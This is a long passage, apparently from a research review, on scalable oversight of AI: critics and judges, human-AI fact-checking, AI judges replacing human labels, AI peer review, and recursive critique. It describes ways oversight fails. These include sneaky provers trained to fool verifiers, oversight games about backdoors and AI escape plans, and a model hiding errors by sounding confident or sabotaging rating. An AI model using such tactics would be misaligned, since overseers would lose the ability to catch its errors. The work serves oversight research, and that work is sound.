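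They conclude that a critic helps only if it is better than the judge and the judge checks its critiques. Their experiments support the first condition better than the second. In both pairings where judges stopped checking, the critic also had no real advantage over the judge, so even perfect use of its critiques would have helped little. In the successful pairings, a judge that always copied the critic's verdict would have done about as well as the actual judge. No pairing combined a clearly better critic with a judge that did not check, which would have tested the second condition separately from the first.

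Still, a judge that copies the critic also copies its errors. Most of these critics' errors were failures to notice a wrong solution, which made up 7–20% of all their verdicts. Critics almost never objected to a correct solution on the logic puzzles, but they did so in 3–11% of verdicts on code, usually because they had traced the program incorrectly. In one case, the critic left out a step that updated a counter, so it predicted the wrong output. When the policy pointed out the missing step, the critic repeated the same faulty trace, so a judge that trusted the critic would have rejected a correct program.

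A critic's agreement is harder to check than its objections, because an objection gives the judge a specific claim to test, while agreement can be tested only by reviewing the whole solution. When Claude Opus 4.5 saw only a solution, it rejected many correct ones. Seeing the critic's opening message as well mostly reassured it. Wrong rejections fell from 21% of all verdicts to under 1%, but wrong approvals rose from 16% to 19%.

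Telling a weak judge to check more does not reliably improve its verdicts, because checking helps only when the judge can do it correctly. In one debate, the policy and critic both correctly said that a program worked. The Qwen3.5-35B judge, which had been told to verify everything independently, claimed that a certain line would corrupt the program's data, even though the line just before it prevented this. Kenton and colleagues similarly found that asking judges to reason before answering made them less accurate or had no significant effect. They suspected that weak judges were replacing the debaters' better reasoning with their own.

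### The first critique and the replies

Almost all the benefit in the successful pairings came from the critic's first message. When Elasky and colleagues removed the later speeches, the judge gave the same verdict in 94–99% of cases, and its scores did not change significantly. On the larger Qwen pairing, a single critique used about half as much text as a full debate. A developer labelling individual answers could therefore ask for just one critique.

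Kenton and colleagues also found no significant difference between one round of debate and three. Khan and colleagues found that extra rounds did not help their strongest model judge and made a weaker one, GPT-3.5, less accurate after the second round. Human judges in that study were no more accurate when they could question the debaters between rounds.

Replies may be more useful when the judge is very weak and its verdicts are training the policy. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) studied training in which a model replaces human raters. The researchers weakened the judge by turning off its step-by-step reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than fifty words. Its verdicts stayed more reliable during training, and the policy became more accurate, when the judge saw a second debater's response as well as the policy's answer. Both improved further when the policy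 could reply. In preliminary tests with the normal judge, the reply made no difference because that judge already did well enough without it.

### When a stronger critic helps

In the experiments so far, a stronger critic has helped a weaker judge when the critic was clearly better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. The judge also needed something to check, such as a certified quotation or an input that made a program fail, and enough skill to check it. Gemma 7B seems to have lacked that skill, even when the debaters had read a text that it had not. The gpt-oss pairing shows that greater general ability in the critic was not enough.

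A developer can look for these conditions before relying on a critic. In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a shorter account of their experiments, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal recommend first comparing the critic's verdicts with the unaided judge's on a small set of answers already known to be right or wrong. They then recommend reading some of the judge's reasoning to see whether it tests the critic's claims or only summarises them. If either check fails, Elasky and colleagues expect that more rounds of debate will not help.

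This audit depends on reliable labels, which can be hard to get even for short programs. In an earlier experiment by the same team on BigCodeBench, a widely used set of Python tasks, judges approved 90% of the solutions that failed the tests after seeing a debate, compared with 30% after seeing only the solution. The team traced the increase to faulty tests and ambiguous instructions. One task was to produce a series covering a range of dates, including both the first and last day. For 1 to 10 January, both debaters produced ten entries and the judge approved, but the test required nine. An automated review later flagged problems in 646 of the 1,140 tasks.

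This difficulty is greater for work that no program can test, such as a research plan. To measure a critic's advantage on research plans, a developer needs experts who can tell which plans are flawed, but a superhuman policy may produce plans that no available expert can judge. The developer would then have to measure the critic on easier work and assume that it has the same advantage on harder work.

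## What the human rater adds as critics improve

If a human rater does no better than copying the critic, a developer could drop the rater and use the critic's verdicts directly. The loss would depend on how often raters are right where the critic is wrong, and on whether anyone can identify those cases in advance.

Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied both questions with a fact-checking task in *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025). Trained fact-checkers labelled 1,918 sentences as accurate or inaccurate. The sentences came from answers that Google's chatbot had given to real users. The researchers then tested an AI fact-checker and 475 people against those labels. The AI, built on Gemini 1.5 Pro, broke each sentence into claims, searched the web, picked out quotations and gave a verdict with reasons. The people came from an online recruitment site and had no particular skill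 in checking facts.

The AI was right about 87.7% of the sentences, compared with 75.1% for individual raters and 80.6% for the majority vote of everyone who rated a sentence. On these averages, the human raters seem unnecessary.

### Handing over the doubtful cases

The AI checked each sentence 50 times, and Jain and colleagues took the share of usable runs that agreed with its most common verdict as its confidence. They accepted the AI's verdict when its confidence was above 62% and used the human majority vote otherwise. This gave people 280 sentences, on which the AI was right 60.5% of the time and the human vote 71.3%. The gain in overall accuracy was:

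*280/1,918 × (71.3 − 60.5) = 14.6% × 10.8 = 1.6 points*

Accuracy therefore rose from 87.7% to 89.3%, or about 30 more sentences judged correctly. The same rule applies to any division of work between people and an AI:

*gain = share of cases handed over × (human accuracy − AI accuracy on those cases)*

As people judge a larger share of cases, their advantage on those cases eventually falls. If they had judged every sentence, their advantage would have been −7.1 points. Jain and colleagues chose the 62% threshold because it was among the best for these same sentences, so the gain might be slightly smaller on new ones.

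As the AI improves, it may be unsure about fewer sentences, or people's advantage on those sentences may shrink. If it were unsure about only 5% of sentences and people kept their 10.8-point advantage on them, human judgments would raise overall accuracy by about half a percentage point. If the AI's accuracy on the doubtful sentences rose to 71.3%, matching people's, human judgments would add nothing, however many sentences people judged.

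This method also depends on the AI having low confidence when it is wrong. About 125 of its roughly 236 mistakes were on sentences where its confidence was above the threshold, so nobody would review them. Even if raters had judged all 280 sentences below the threshold perfectly, overall accuracy would have risen only to about 93.5%.

### Showing evidence without a verdict

Jain and colleagues also gave raters the AI's output. This was a hard test because on the doubtful sentences the AI was less accurate than the people it was helping. They tried nine versions, each with a separate group of raters. The table shows individual accuracy for two of these groups and for an unassisted group. The figure marked "about" was calculated from the published averages.

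| What raters saw | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong | All doubtful sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistance | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and selected quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| Quotations, reasoning and verdicts | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

Seeing the AI's verdict made raters much more accurate when the verdict was right and much less accurate when it was wrong. Showing only quotations helped less when the AI was right but did no harm when it was wrong, and was the only version that significantly improved overall accuracy. A bonus for accurate ratings did not stop raters from relying too much on the verdicts.

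A critique falls between these two kinds of help because it can point the rater to evidence but also contains a judgment that the answer is flawed. The results suggest that critiques work better when they present evidence and leave the overall verdict to the rater.

The researchers then collected more ratings from people who saw the quotations. A majority vote was right on 84.5% of the doubtful sentences, which brought overall accuracy to 91.3%. However, the 89.3% for unassisted raters came from the first round of the study, and many of the assisted raters had gained practice since then.

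A later round suggests that practice mattered a lot. Individual accuracy without assistance had risen from 75.1% to 82.7% on the full set. When raters judged only the doubtful sentences, overall accuracy was 90.3% without assistance and 90.5% with quotations, so the quotations no longer made a real difference. Showing raters everything, including the AI's verdict and confidence, reduced overall accuracy to 88.9%.

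Practice therefore increased what people added to the AI from 1.6 points to 2.6, without help from the AI. The comparison may understate the improvement, because fewer people rated each sentence in the later round, which makes majority votes less reliable.

### When a team beats its better member

Jain and colleagues' results fit a pattern in earlier research. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, each of which measured people alone, an AI alone and the two together. It reports the differences as Hedges' *g*, roughly the number of standard deviations between two averages.

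| Comparison | Average *g* |
|---|---|
| Team against people alone | +0.64 |
| Team against whichever was better alone | −0.23 |
| The same, where people were better than the AI | +0.46 |
| The same, where the AI was better than people | −0.54 |

People usually did better with the AI's help than without it, but the human-AI team usually did worse than the better of the two working alone. A study that compares only assisted and unassisted raters can therefore show a clear benefit even when the AI alone would have done better than the team.

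Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate the pattern with an experiment in which people made the final decision after seeing an AI's prediction. When the task was to spot fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and people with the AI 69%. When the task was to identify birds, the AI alone was again right 73% of the time, but people alone were right 81% and people with the AI 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to overrule the AI. If so, raters get worse at using a critic as the work becomes too hard for them.

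Neither explanations nor confidence scores made a significant difference on average. People made the final decision in over 95% of the systems. Only three experiments gave people and the AI separate parts of the task, and their average effect was positive but too uncertain to support a conclusion. Most of the research was on tasks such as classifying images or predicting prices, and it predates current language models.

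Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, reanalysed the same studies and argue that most gave people little chance to learn when to trust the AI. A typical study had one session, no practice and no feedback on which answers were right. Only 10 of the 74 papers included such feedback. When people saw the AI's explanations but got no feedback, teams did worse than the better of the human or the AI alone (*g* = −0.31). When they got both, teams tended to do better (*g* = 0.30), although the uncertainty range included zero.

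No study in the collection varied feedback experimentally, so something else about those studies may explain the difference. Giving raters feedback also requires knowing the right answers. A developer can train raters on answers with planted flaws, but what they learn about a critic's reliability from those answers may not hold for the subtler flaws in a stronger model's answers.

### Answering what one knows and deferring on the rest

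A person and a model can do better together than either does alone, even if the person detects no errors in unfamiliar answers. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, came to suspect that this had happened in an influential 2022 experiment by Samuel Bowman and colleagues at Anthropic. In that experiment, people who could talk to a language model answered difficult questions better than the people or the model did alone. Bowman and colleagues thought that strategies such as cross-examining the model had contributed to the improvement.

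Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the conversations about factual questions and found that people did best when they did not talk to the model at all. Those who answered correctly had sent an average of 4.5 messages, compared with 5.6 for those who answered wrongly. People may have answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answer to the rest. Harder questions might also have led to longer conversations, so the pattern doesn't prove that people did this. The pattern did not appear in the experiment's other task, which was about long stories that participants had no time to read in full.

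The strategy works for a while. Suppose a person knows the answers to 30 of 100 questions and the model is right 70% of the time, whether or not the person knows the answer. The person gets 30 right and accepts the model's answers to the other 70, of which 49 are right. The total is 79, nine more than the model alone. If the model improves to 95%, the total is 96.5 and the person adds only 1.5. In general:

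*gain = share the person knows × (1 − model's accuracy on those questions)*

This is the same rule as in the fact-checking study, with human accuracy set at 100%. The gain disappears once the model knows everything the person knows. The person also accepts every wrong answer to the questions they don't know, which are the questions scalable oversight is meant to address.

In the first of their own two experiments, Recchia and colleagues had 192 people answer difficult two-option questions with help from GPT-3.5. The model alone was right 75% of the time, and people who talked to it were right 69% of the time. When people saw the model argue for both options, their accuracy was 73%, not significantly different from the model alone.

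The main experiment gave people more time. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers each answered 48 questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and translation from the invented language Lojban. For each question, they first gave their own estimate, then saw GPT-4's answer, and then spent about 20 minutes researching it online. They knew the model was usually but not always right. Half also received a list of research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer.

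The group with the list was right 73% of the time and the other group 74%, which is not a significant difference. Someone who accepted every GPT-4 answer would have been right 75% of the time.

Research also made people more confident in GPT-4's answers, including the wrong ones, though the increase was smaller for those. This may be because, according to their notes, many participants looked for something that contradicted the model, found nothing they could recognise as a contradiction, and took this as confirmation. One reported having "no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided".

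Experts examined the questions GPT-4 had answered wrongly and thought that only 39% of its research suggestions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer. A better critic might have pointed directly to the error, so the experiment doesn't rule out useful critiques. But it makes simple deference an important comparison for any method of oversight.

### How many human labels a judge can replace

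Even a developer who stops using raters for everyday judgements needs some human labels to measure the AI judge's accuracy. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proved a limit on how many of these labels the judge can replace.

Suppose a developer wants to know how often a new model answers correctly. An AI judge can score thousands of answers cheaply, but its average will be wrong if it is too strict or too lenient. The developer therefore has people score a small random sample as well, and uses it to correct the judge:

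*estimate = judge's average over many answers + average of (true score − judge's score) in the sample*

If the judge approves 80% of all 10,000 answers, and in the sample it approves 79% and people approve 73%, the corrected estimate is 74%.

The more closely the judge's verdicts follow the true ones, the fewer human labels the correction needs. If *ρ* is the correlation between them, each human label can be worth at most this many labels used without a judge:

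*1 / (1 − ρ²)*

Dorner and colleagues proved that *ρ²* cannot exceed one half if the judge is right at least half the time but no more often than the model it evaluates. Such a judge can at best halve the number of human labels needed, however many answers it scores.

Suppose a model answers 90 of 100 questions correctly, and the judge rejects all ten wrong answers and ten of the right ones. The judge's verdicts are then correct 90% of the time, *ρ²* is 0.44, and each human label is worth 1.8 labels collected without the judge. To estimate the model's accuracy to within two percentage points with 95% confidence, the developer would need about 860 human labels without the judge and 480 with it. A judge that approved all 100 answers would also be correct 90% of the time but would save no labels.

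The judge in the example makes as many mistakes as the model, so measuring the judge's mistakes takes nearly as large a sample as measuring the model directly.

The theorem has several assumptions:

- Every answer is either right or wrong. Dorner and colleagues prove a similar limit for graded judge scores, but only for the standard method of correction.
- The human labels are correct and cover a random sample of answers.
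- The estimate is unbiased, which means that it would be right on average over many samples.
- The method uses only the scores, without modelling which kinds of question the judge finds hard.

It also applies only to estimating a model's average performance. It does not limit how many individual training answers an AI can label or how much a critique can help a rater.

The limit is higher if judging is easier than answering. A judge that makes a fraction *ε* of the model's mistakes can make each label worth up to 2/*ε* labels, so a judge that makes a fifth as many mistakes could make each label worth up to ten. On two sets of test questions, Dorner and colleagues found that the benefit stayed below a factor of two except when leading models judged the much weaker Llama-2-7B. Those models are now old, but the theorem depends only on how the judge compares with the model, so it also applies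 to a new model and a judge of the same generation.

An uncorrected judge can even rank better models lower. This happens on yes-or-no questions if several new models are right wherever the judge is right and differ only in how many of its mistakes they avoid. Each correct answer where the judge is wrong counts as a disagreement and lowers the model's score, so the best model gets the lowest score.

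Dorner and colleagues' limit also applies to online workers if their majority vote is less accurate than the model. The most reliable labels are the ones that matter, which is why Jain and colleagues used trained fact-checkers, not their online raters, to decide which sentences were accurate.

### AI and human reviews of 82 papers

Fact-checking has a single right answer for each sentence, while a critic's comments on a research paper can be correct but trivial, or important but poorly supported. Kim, Yoon and colleagues (May 2026) compared human and AI comments of this kind in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*. They took 82 papers from *Nature* and related journals, with the original referees' reports, and had three AI models review the early manuscripts those referees had seen. Each model could also read the supplementary files and any code. Then 45 scientists spent 469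 hours rating 2,960 criticisms.

| Reviewer | Correct criticisms | Correct, significant and well supported |
|---|---|---|
| Top-rated human on each paper | 92.3% | 48.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 50.2% |
| Lowest-rated human on each paper | 79.1% | 36.2% |

GPT-5.2's criticisms met all three standards significantly more often than those of the best human referee, though they were wrong nearly twice as often. The other two models' criticisms met all three about as often as the best referee's. The models could make at most five criticisms per paper, while referees averaged nearly nine. This gave the models more reason to leave out minor points, which may explain some of the AI advantage.

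The AI and human reviews often contained different criticisms. About a quarter of the AI criticisms matched nothing in the human reviews, and 82% of these were correct. Together, the three AI reviews contained only 46% of the referees' criticisms, even though they covered the same parts of the paper in 83% of cases. Replacing the referees with the three models would therefore have lost more than half of the referees' specific criticisms.

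Using several models added less variety than using several people. Kim and colleagues paired criticisms of the same paper by different reviewers. About 21% of the pairs from two models made the same point, compared with about 3% of the pairs from two people. They used another model to compare the criticisms and corrected the results for its error rate.

The scientists' comments suggest that a knowledgeable rater can add an understanding of what a field accepts as normal. The scientists complained most often that the models lacked this. GPT-5.2 criticised a particle physics paper for not giving outsiders enough detail to reproduce its analysis. The scientist agreed that the details were missing, but explained that researchers at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, keep them internal and are not expected to publish them. In another case, Claude criticised an air-quality paper for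 not correcting a known bias, although the paper corrects it in a passage of seven lines and an equation.

A careful rater can easily catch the second mistake by reading the paper, and a better AI should make it less often. Catching the first takes knowledge of the field. As in the teams of humans and CriticGPT, human raters would contribute here largely by removing or toning down criticisms that should not count against the work.

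AI models were also useful because they checked statistical assumptions and read the code more often than referees did. One scientist said they did not regularly inspect code because it took too much time.

Kim and colleagues then tested whether a model could replace the scientists in rating the criticisms. Claude Opus 4.7 agreed with the scientists on whether a criticism was correct 87.9% of the time, and two scientists agreed with each other 85.8% of the time. But most criticisms were correct, so raters would often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this, and by that measure even the scientists' agreement with each other was only fair, at 0.28.

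The researchers also built a benchmark in which an AI judge does the rating. Its scores differ markedly from the scientists':

| Reviewer | Met all three standards, according to scientists | According to the AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 60.0% | 88.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 53.1% | 75.5% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 50.2% | 53.4% |

The benchmark covers 78 papers instead of 82, so the columns are not exactly comparable, but four papers cannot explain a 29-point gap. The AI judge ranked the models in the same order as the scientists did, but gave GPT-5.2 a lead over Gemini about three and a half times as large. A developer who saw only the AI judge's scores would think a rater had little left to remove from GPT-5.2's reviews.

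### Values, independent errors and trust

Jain and colleagues give three reasons to keep people involved even if AI raters become more accurate overall. The first is that some questions are about what people want, so human judgements define the right answer and an AI can only predict them. People's values also change, and new situations raise questions that earlier ratings haven't settled.

This is a good reason to ask people, but a weak reason to rely on any single rater. When the scientists in the peer-review study rated how significant a criticism was on a three-level scale, they agreed with each other only 60% of the time. Some of that disagreement will reflect real differences in values, so a developer has to decide whose judgement to use. People can also express their values by writing the rules that an AI judge applies, without rating every answer.

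The second reason is that people and models make different mistakes. According to the Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses*, a study of over 40,000 diagnoses found that groups combining human and AI diagnoses were more accurate than groups of only people or only AI models, because their errors tended to cancel out. But a rater who sees the AI's conclusion first may repeat its mistake, as the freelancers did in the experiment by Recchia and colleagues. Asking raters for a judgement before they see the critique would keep them more independent, and earlier research that Jain and colleagues cite found that doing so can reduce overreliance.

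Trust is the third reason. A capable AI might learn to sabotage the rating process, and people have much more experience guarding against dishonest people than dishonest models. A milder version of the problem arises when a developer uses the same AI judge to build a system and to test it. *When the LLM Judge Is Also a System Component* warns that the test stops being meaningful once systems learn to imitate the judge.

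Giving people only the doubtful cases does little to address this concern, because the AI's confidence then determines what they see. A model could hide an error just by appearing confident. Having people check a random sample of the confident verdicts would be a better safeguard, and it would provide the kind of labels that Dorner and colleagues' method needs. The 280 doubtful sentences in the fact-checking study could not provide such labels, because they were much harder than the rest.

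But the people who check the sample must be accurate enough. On the sentences where the AI was confident, it was right about 92% of the time, while the online raters' majority vote was right about 82% of the time. If those raters had overruled the AI, they would have introduced more errors than they removed.

### Noise and cost

Human judgement also takes a lot of time for what it adds. In the first round of the fact-checking study, each sentence received about five and a half ratings, and people completed about 25 ratings an hour. At that pace, rating the 280 doubtful sentences took about 61 hours and produced about 30 more correct verdicts, or about two hours per additional correct verdict. The true time was probably longer, because doubtful sentences take longer to check. Every form of AI assistance that Jain and colleagues tried slowed people down further.

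*EuroExec* (2026), a benchmark of business decisions, relies on human experts because its developers consider them the best judges of open-ended work. The developers acknowledge that another group of experts would give different scores, and that repeating the whole study for each new model soon becomes impractical.

If raters' errors are random, noise matters less than cost, because collecting more ratings averages the noise out. In the fact-checking study, a majority vote was more accurate than individual raters every time. Voting doesn't remove errors that raters share, such as believing an answer must be right because they found nothing that contradicts it.

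The best use of limited human time depends on the purpose. Raters add most to routine factual verdicts when they see only cases where they have a measured advantage over the AI, and the share of such cases may shrink with each new model. A smaller number of very reliable labels is more useful than many ordinary ones for checking the AI judge, but Jain and colleagues expect such labels to become harder to obtain as AI improves.

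## Whether assistance can keep pace over successive models

If reliable human labels become harder to obtain as AI improves, developers will have to rely more on models to supervise other models. The usual proposal is to do this in steps, starting with a model that people can still judge well. That model serves as the critic while developers train a somewhat stronger one, which then becomes the critic for its own successor. This keeps each critic close in strength to the model it reviews, even as people fall further behind the newest model.

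In his interview with Filan, Leike described a process in which a roughly human-level system works out how to align its successor, or make it behave as people intend, and that successor does the same for the next system. Recchia and colleagues describe a related proposal, recursive reward modelling, in which models that have learned to predict human preferences help to train more capable ones. Leike does not expect this to work indefinitely, but he argues in *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach* that it only has to last until AI can do much of the alignment research. He also wants people to rate each piece of assistance separately before using it to judge the larger task, so that they can trace the judgements back to ones they can make themselves.

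If a critic misses a flaw, that flaw can become part of the next model, which is also the next critic. The chance that assistance keeps working over successive models depends on how likely it is to work at each step and how many steps there are.

### Separate ratings for overseer and overseen

Engels and colleagues put numbers on this by treating oversight as a game. One model, the overseer, tries to catch the other, which tries to get past it. Each model plays both roles against many opponents and receives two Elo ratings, *E<sub>G</sub>* for its skill as overseer and *E<sub>H</sub>* for its skill at evading oversight. When two models meet, the overseer's chance of winning is:

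*1 / (1 + 10<sup>(E<sub>H</sub> − E<sub>G</sub>)/400</sup>)*

An overseer with the same rating as its opponent wins half the time. One rated 200 points lower wins 24% of the time, and one rated 400 points lower wins 9%.

The researchers then asked how these ratings change as models become more capable in general. They assumed each rating follows a line with two flat ends. Below some level of general ability, a model can't play the game at all, so small improvements don't change its rating. Above that level, its rating rises steadily until it plays as well as anyone can, and further ability adds nothing.

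One test of this used a counting game in which two players take turns adding one to four to a running total, and whoever reaches 21 wins. A player who can stop on 1, 6, 11 and 16 cannot lose. Language models wrote programs to play the game, and the programs' ratings roughly followed the expected pattern, levelling off once models had found the winning strategy.

Between the flat ends, what matters is the slope of each line, or how many rating points a model gains in a role for each point of general ability. If the overseer and the overseen model both improve by the same amount, then:

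*change in the overseer's lead = (overseer's slope − overseen model's slope) × improvement in general ability*

Suppose the overseer and its opponent start with equal ratings in the game and both gain 400 points of general ability. If the overseer's slope is 1 and its opponent's is 1.5, the overseer gains 400 rating points and its opponent gains 600. The overseer's chance of winning falls from 50% to 24%, and another 400 points of general ability for both lowers it to 9%. With the slopes reversed, its chance rises to 76% and then 91%. Oversight can therefore fail even if every new overseer is better than the last. If the overseer reaches its upper plateau first, its slope falls to zero and further progress helps only its opponent.

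### How many steps to take

A developer can cover a large gap in general ability in one step or several smaller steps. With several steps, each overseer oversees a model only slightly more capable than itself, but every step has to succeed.

Take a starting overseer and a target model that is 400 points ahead of it in general ability. Both slopes are 1, and the starting overseer's rating in the game equals the target's. Splitting the gap evenly gives these results:

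| Steps | General gap at each step | Overseer's lead in the game | Chance of success at each step | Chance that all steps succeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 200 | 200 | 76% | 58% |
| 4 | 100 | 300 | 85% | 52% |
| 8 | 50 | 350 | 88% | 37% |

Going from one step to two helps because each overseer faces an easier opponent. Each further step makes the opponents only slightly easier but adds another chance to fail.

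The example is generous to the overseer. It assumes the overseer is level in the game with a target that is 400 points more capable in general, so the overseer must have a 400-point lead in the game over a model of its own general ability. Suppose overseer and opponent are level in the game when their general ability is equal. Across the same 400-point general gap, a single step succeeds 9% of the time and two steps only 6%, because each of the two has a 24% chance. Engels and colleagues proved that one step is best in this case. Taking many steps is better only when the game strongly favours the overseer, and the best number then approaches one for about every 174 points of the general gap.

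Even a very reliable step is likely to fail eventually if developers have to repeat it many times. If each round has a 99% chance of success, the chance that 69 rounds in a row all succeed is about half. Engels and colleagues make a similar calculation for how long people would keep control of AI if a single failure meant losing control permanently.

### What the games measured

One of the games was debate, with the judge as overseer and the debaters trying to win regardless of the truth. On questions about common misconceptions, more capable judges had higher ratings while debaters' ratings stayed about the same, which is the pattern a developer would want. Even so, at a 400-point gap in general capability, the estimated chance of successful oversight was 51.7%, close to the 50% a judge would get by tossing a coin. In the other three games, which involved finding a hidden traitor, a backdoor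 in code or an AI's escape plan, the estimates were between 9% and 14%, and the overseer's rating did not always rise faster with general capability than its opponent's.

These figures are a poor forecast for real systems. The games are small, and the models in them were told to deceive. Engels and colleagues measured general ability by Chatbot Arena rating, which is an imperfect proxy. They also tested only single steps, and calculated the results for longer chains by assuming that the fitted lines continue without levelling off and that success at one step does not affect the next.

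In practice, the steps would probably affect each other. If a missed flaw makes the next overseer worse, the chain is less likely to hold than multiplying the steps' success rates would suggest. But if one rare blind spot causes most failures, they will tend to happen together, and more chains may have no failures at all.

No person acted as an overseer either. Raters do not become more able with each generation of models, so their own slope is close to zero and any improvement has to come from the critic. The closest evidence from work with raters is the 2022 finding that, as models got larger, their critiques improved faster than their summaries became harder to fault. This corresponds to a favourable slope, but on one fairly easy task.

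### Critiques of critiques

When a critique is too hard for a rater to judge, a critique of that critique could help. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* that critiquing a critique is easier than critiquing the original work, for much the same reason that checking an answer is easier than writing one. A long proof may be hard to review, but a critique of it has already picked out the steps that matter. They also suggest that this pattern continues, so people could supervise difficult work by judging critiques several levels removed from it.

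In the experiments, two people answer a multiple-choice question and explain their reasoning. A critic reads and compares both answers, then answers the question too. At the next level, someone reads the two original answers and two critiques, then decides on an answer. Unlike debaters, participants have no side to defend, so a critic can reject both answers or accept one that both people gave.

Thirty-two graduates worked on five sets of 64 questions. Each level takes more work than the last. A critique of critiques builds on two answers and two critiques, so it takes five contributions, counting itself. The fairest comparison is therefore with a majority vote of three critiques, which also takes five.

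| Questions | Answering alone | Critique | Critique of critiques | Vote of three critiques |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 66.3% | 82.5% | 90.6% | 86.6% |
| Chinese reading | 71.6% | 78.7% | 84.4% | 84.4% |
| Civil service exam | 69.7% | 84.4% | 85.9% | 84.9% |
| Reasoning about figures | 65.0% | 75.0% | 79.7% | 77.1% |
| English reading | 49.1% | 58.1% | 60.9% | 60.8% |

Accuracy rose at each level on all five sets. Participants also became more confident, and on four of the sets they took less time. But most of the higher level's advantage disappears when it is compared with voting. The difference exceeded one question, or 1.6 percentage points, only in mathematics and figure reasoning. The researchers tried a third level on mathematics and English, and it beat the best vote of equal effort by about two questions on each.

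The researchers then replaced the earlier contributors with Qwen2.5 models and used harder mathematics and English questions that the models answered better than the participants did. Participants now read only what a model had written before giving their own answer.

| What people read | Mathematics, 7B model | Mathematics, 72B model | English, 7B model | English, 72B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
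| Nothing | 43.8% | 43.8% | 34.4% | 34.4% |
| The model's answers | 53.1% | 68.8% | 59.4% | 67.2% |
| Its critiques as well | 56.3% | 70.3% | 67.2% | 64.1% |
| Its critiques of those critiques as well | 54.7% | 65.6% | 64.1% | 71.9% |

In ten of the twelve cases with a model's help, people were more accurate than the model output they had just judged, by up to 8.6 points. Wen and colleagues take this as evidence that people can supervise a model that is better than they are at the task. But most of the improvement came from seeing the model's answers. Adding critiques helped in three of the four series, but adding another level of critiques lowered accuracy in three of the four. The researchers also left out questions that a model always got right or always got wrong, so the experiment provides little evidence about errors that a model makes every time.

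Models did worse than people when they had to do all the levels of critique themselves. Across five test sets, their critiques and higher-level critiques usually failed to improve much on the first answers. On difficult questions, Qwen2.5-14B's critique reached the right answer 98.4% of the time when both answers it read were right, 55.5% when only one was right, and 1.1% when both were wrong. Further levels did not change this pattern. The model mostly repeated the answer when the two it read agreed, and could barely tell which was right when they disagreed.

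Those models are now old, and task-specific training could change the result, as it did for critique-checking in *DeepSeekMath-V2*. But if the first critique misses a mistake in the answer, the mistake remains a problem at every later level of critique unless someone returns to the original work.

### Making answers easier to check

There may be some answers that no critic can justify or refute. In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, Leike discusses an AI system that predicts biological processes well enough to design a drug but can't explain why the drug works. An equally capable critic couldn't explain it either, so a rater couldn't judge the drug's safety without human trials, which could miss side effects that take years to appear.

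Leike replies that the critic can at least point out that the evidence is missing, and the developer can then reject the answer. For instance, if a program relies on a number being prime, the policy has to show that it is. This would protect against a deceptive policy, but the developer would also throw away correct work that the policy can't support. How much the developer loses depends on how often policies give evidence that others can follow, which training can change.

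In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a strong model to write solutions that a much weaker one could check. The strong model, called the *prover*, solved school mathematics problems with known answers. The weak model, called the *verifier*, had about a thousandth of the prover's pretraining compute and learned to predict whether a solution was correct.

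Training alternated between the prover and the verifier. The researchers told the prover to be either helpful or sneaky, and rewarded it for solutions that convinced the verifier, provided they were correct in the helpful role and wrong in the sneaky role. They then added both kinds of solution to the verifier's training examples and started a new round. Tricks that had worked before were less likely to work again, so the sneaky prover needed more and more training to find new ones.

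In an example from OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna. In the first round, the sneaky prover correctly worked out that Shawna is 9, then claimed that five times nine is 36. By the third round, it calculated Shawna's age as three times five, then correctly multiplied 15 by five to get 75 for her father's age. The mistake now came at an earlier step, and the later steps were consistent with it. Zhou and colleagues found the same kind of error in strong policies that nobody had asked to deceive.

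### The cost in accuracy

To test whether people benefited too, Kirchner and colleagues gave contractors 45 seconds to judge each solution. They also tested a prover trained only to get the right answer. It solved the most problems, but it began working through each one in several ways, and its solutions eventually became largely unintelligible. Contractors made nearly twice as many errors on its highly optimised solutions as on less optimised ones.

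Contractors judged the helpful prover's solutions faster and more accurately over the rounds of training. By the end they judged them about as well as those of the original model, which had learned from mathematics written by people. But the helpful prover's own accuracy improved only half as much as it did with training for right answers alone. Kirchner and colleagues call this shortfall a *legibility tax*.

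Training worked best when the verifier was much weaker than the prover. It went similarly with verifiers that had between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's compute. With a ten-thousandth of the compute, training became unstable and produced weak provers whose solutions were hard to follow. With a verifier as large as the prover, the solutions were accurate but still hard to follow, and the verifier did not become harder to fool. The researchers suspect that a prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a verifier like itself, though they could not rule out poorly chosen training settings.

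Rewarding the prover only for convincing the verifier, which is closer to ordinary RLHF, did not noticeably help contractors judge its solutions, but this result comes from a pilot study with design flaws. The main method needs known answers for training, and the researchers tried it only on easy problems with fairly standard solutions. Contractors might also have judged untidy solutions better if they had had more than 45 seconds.

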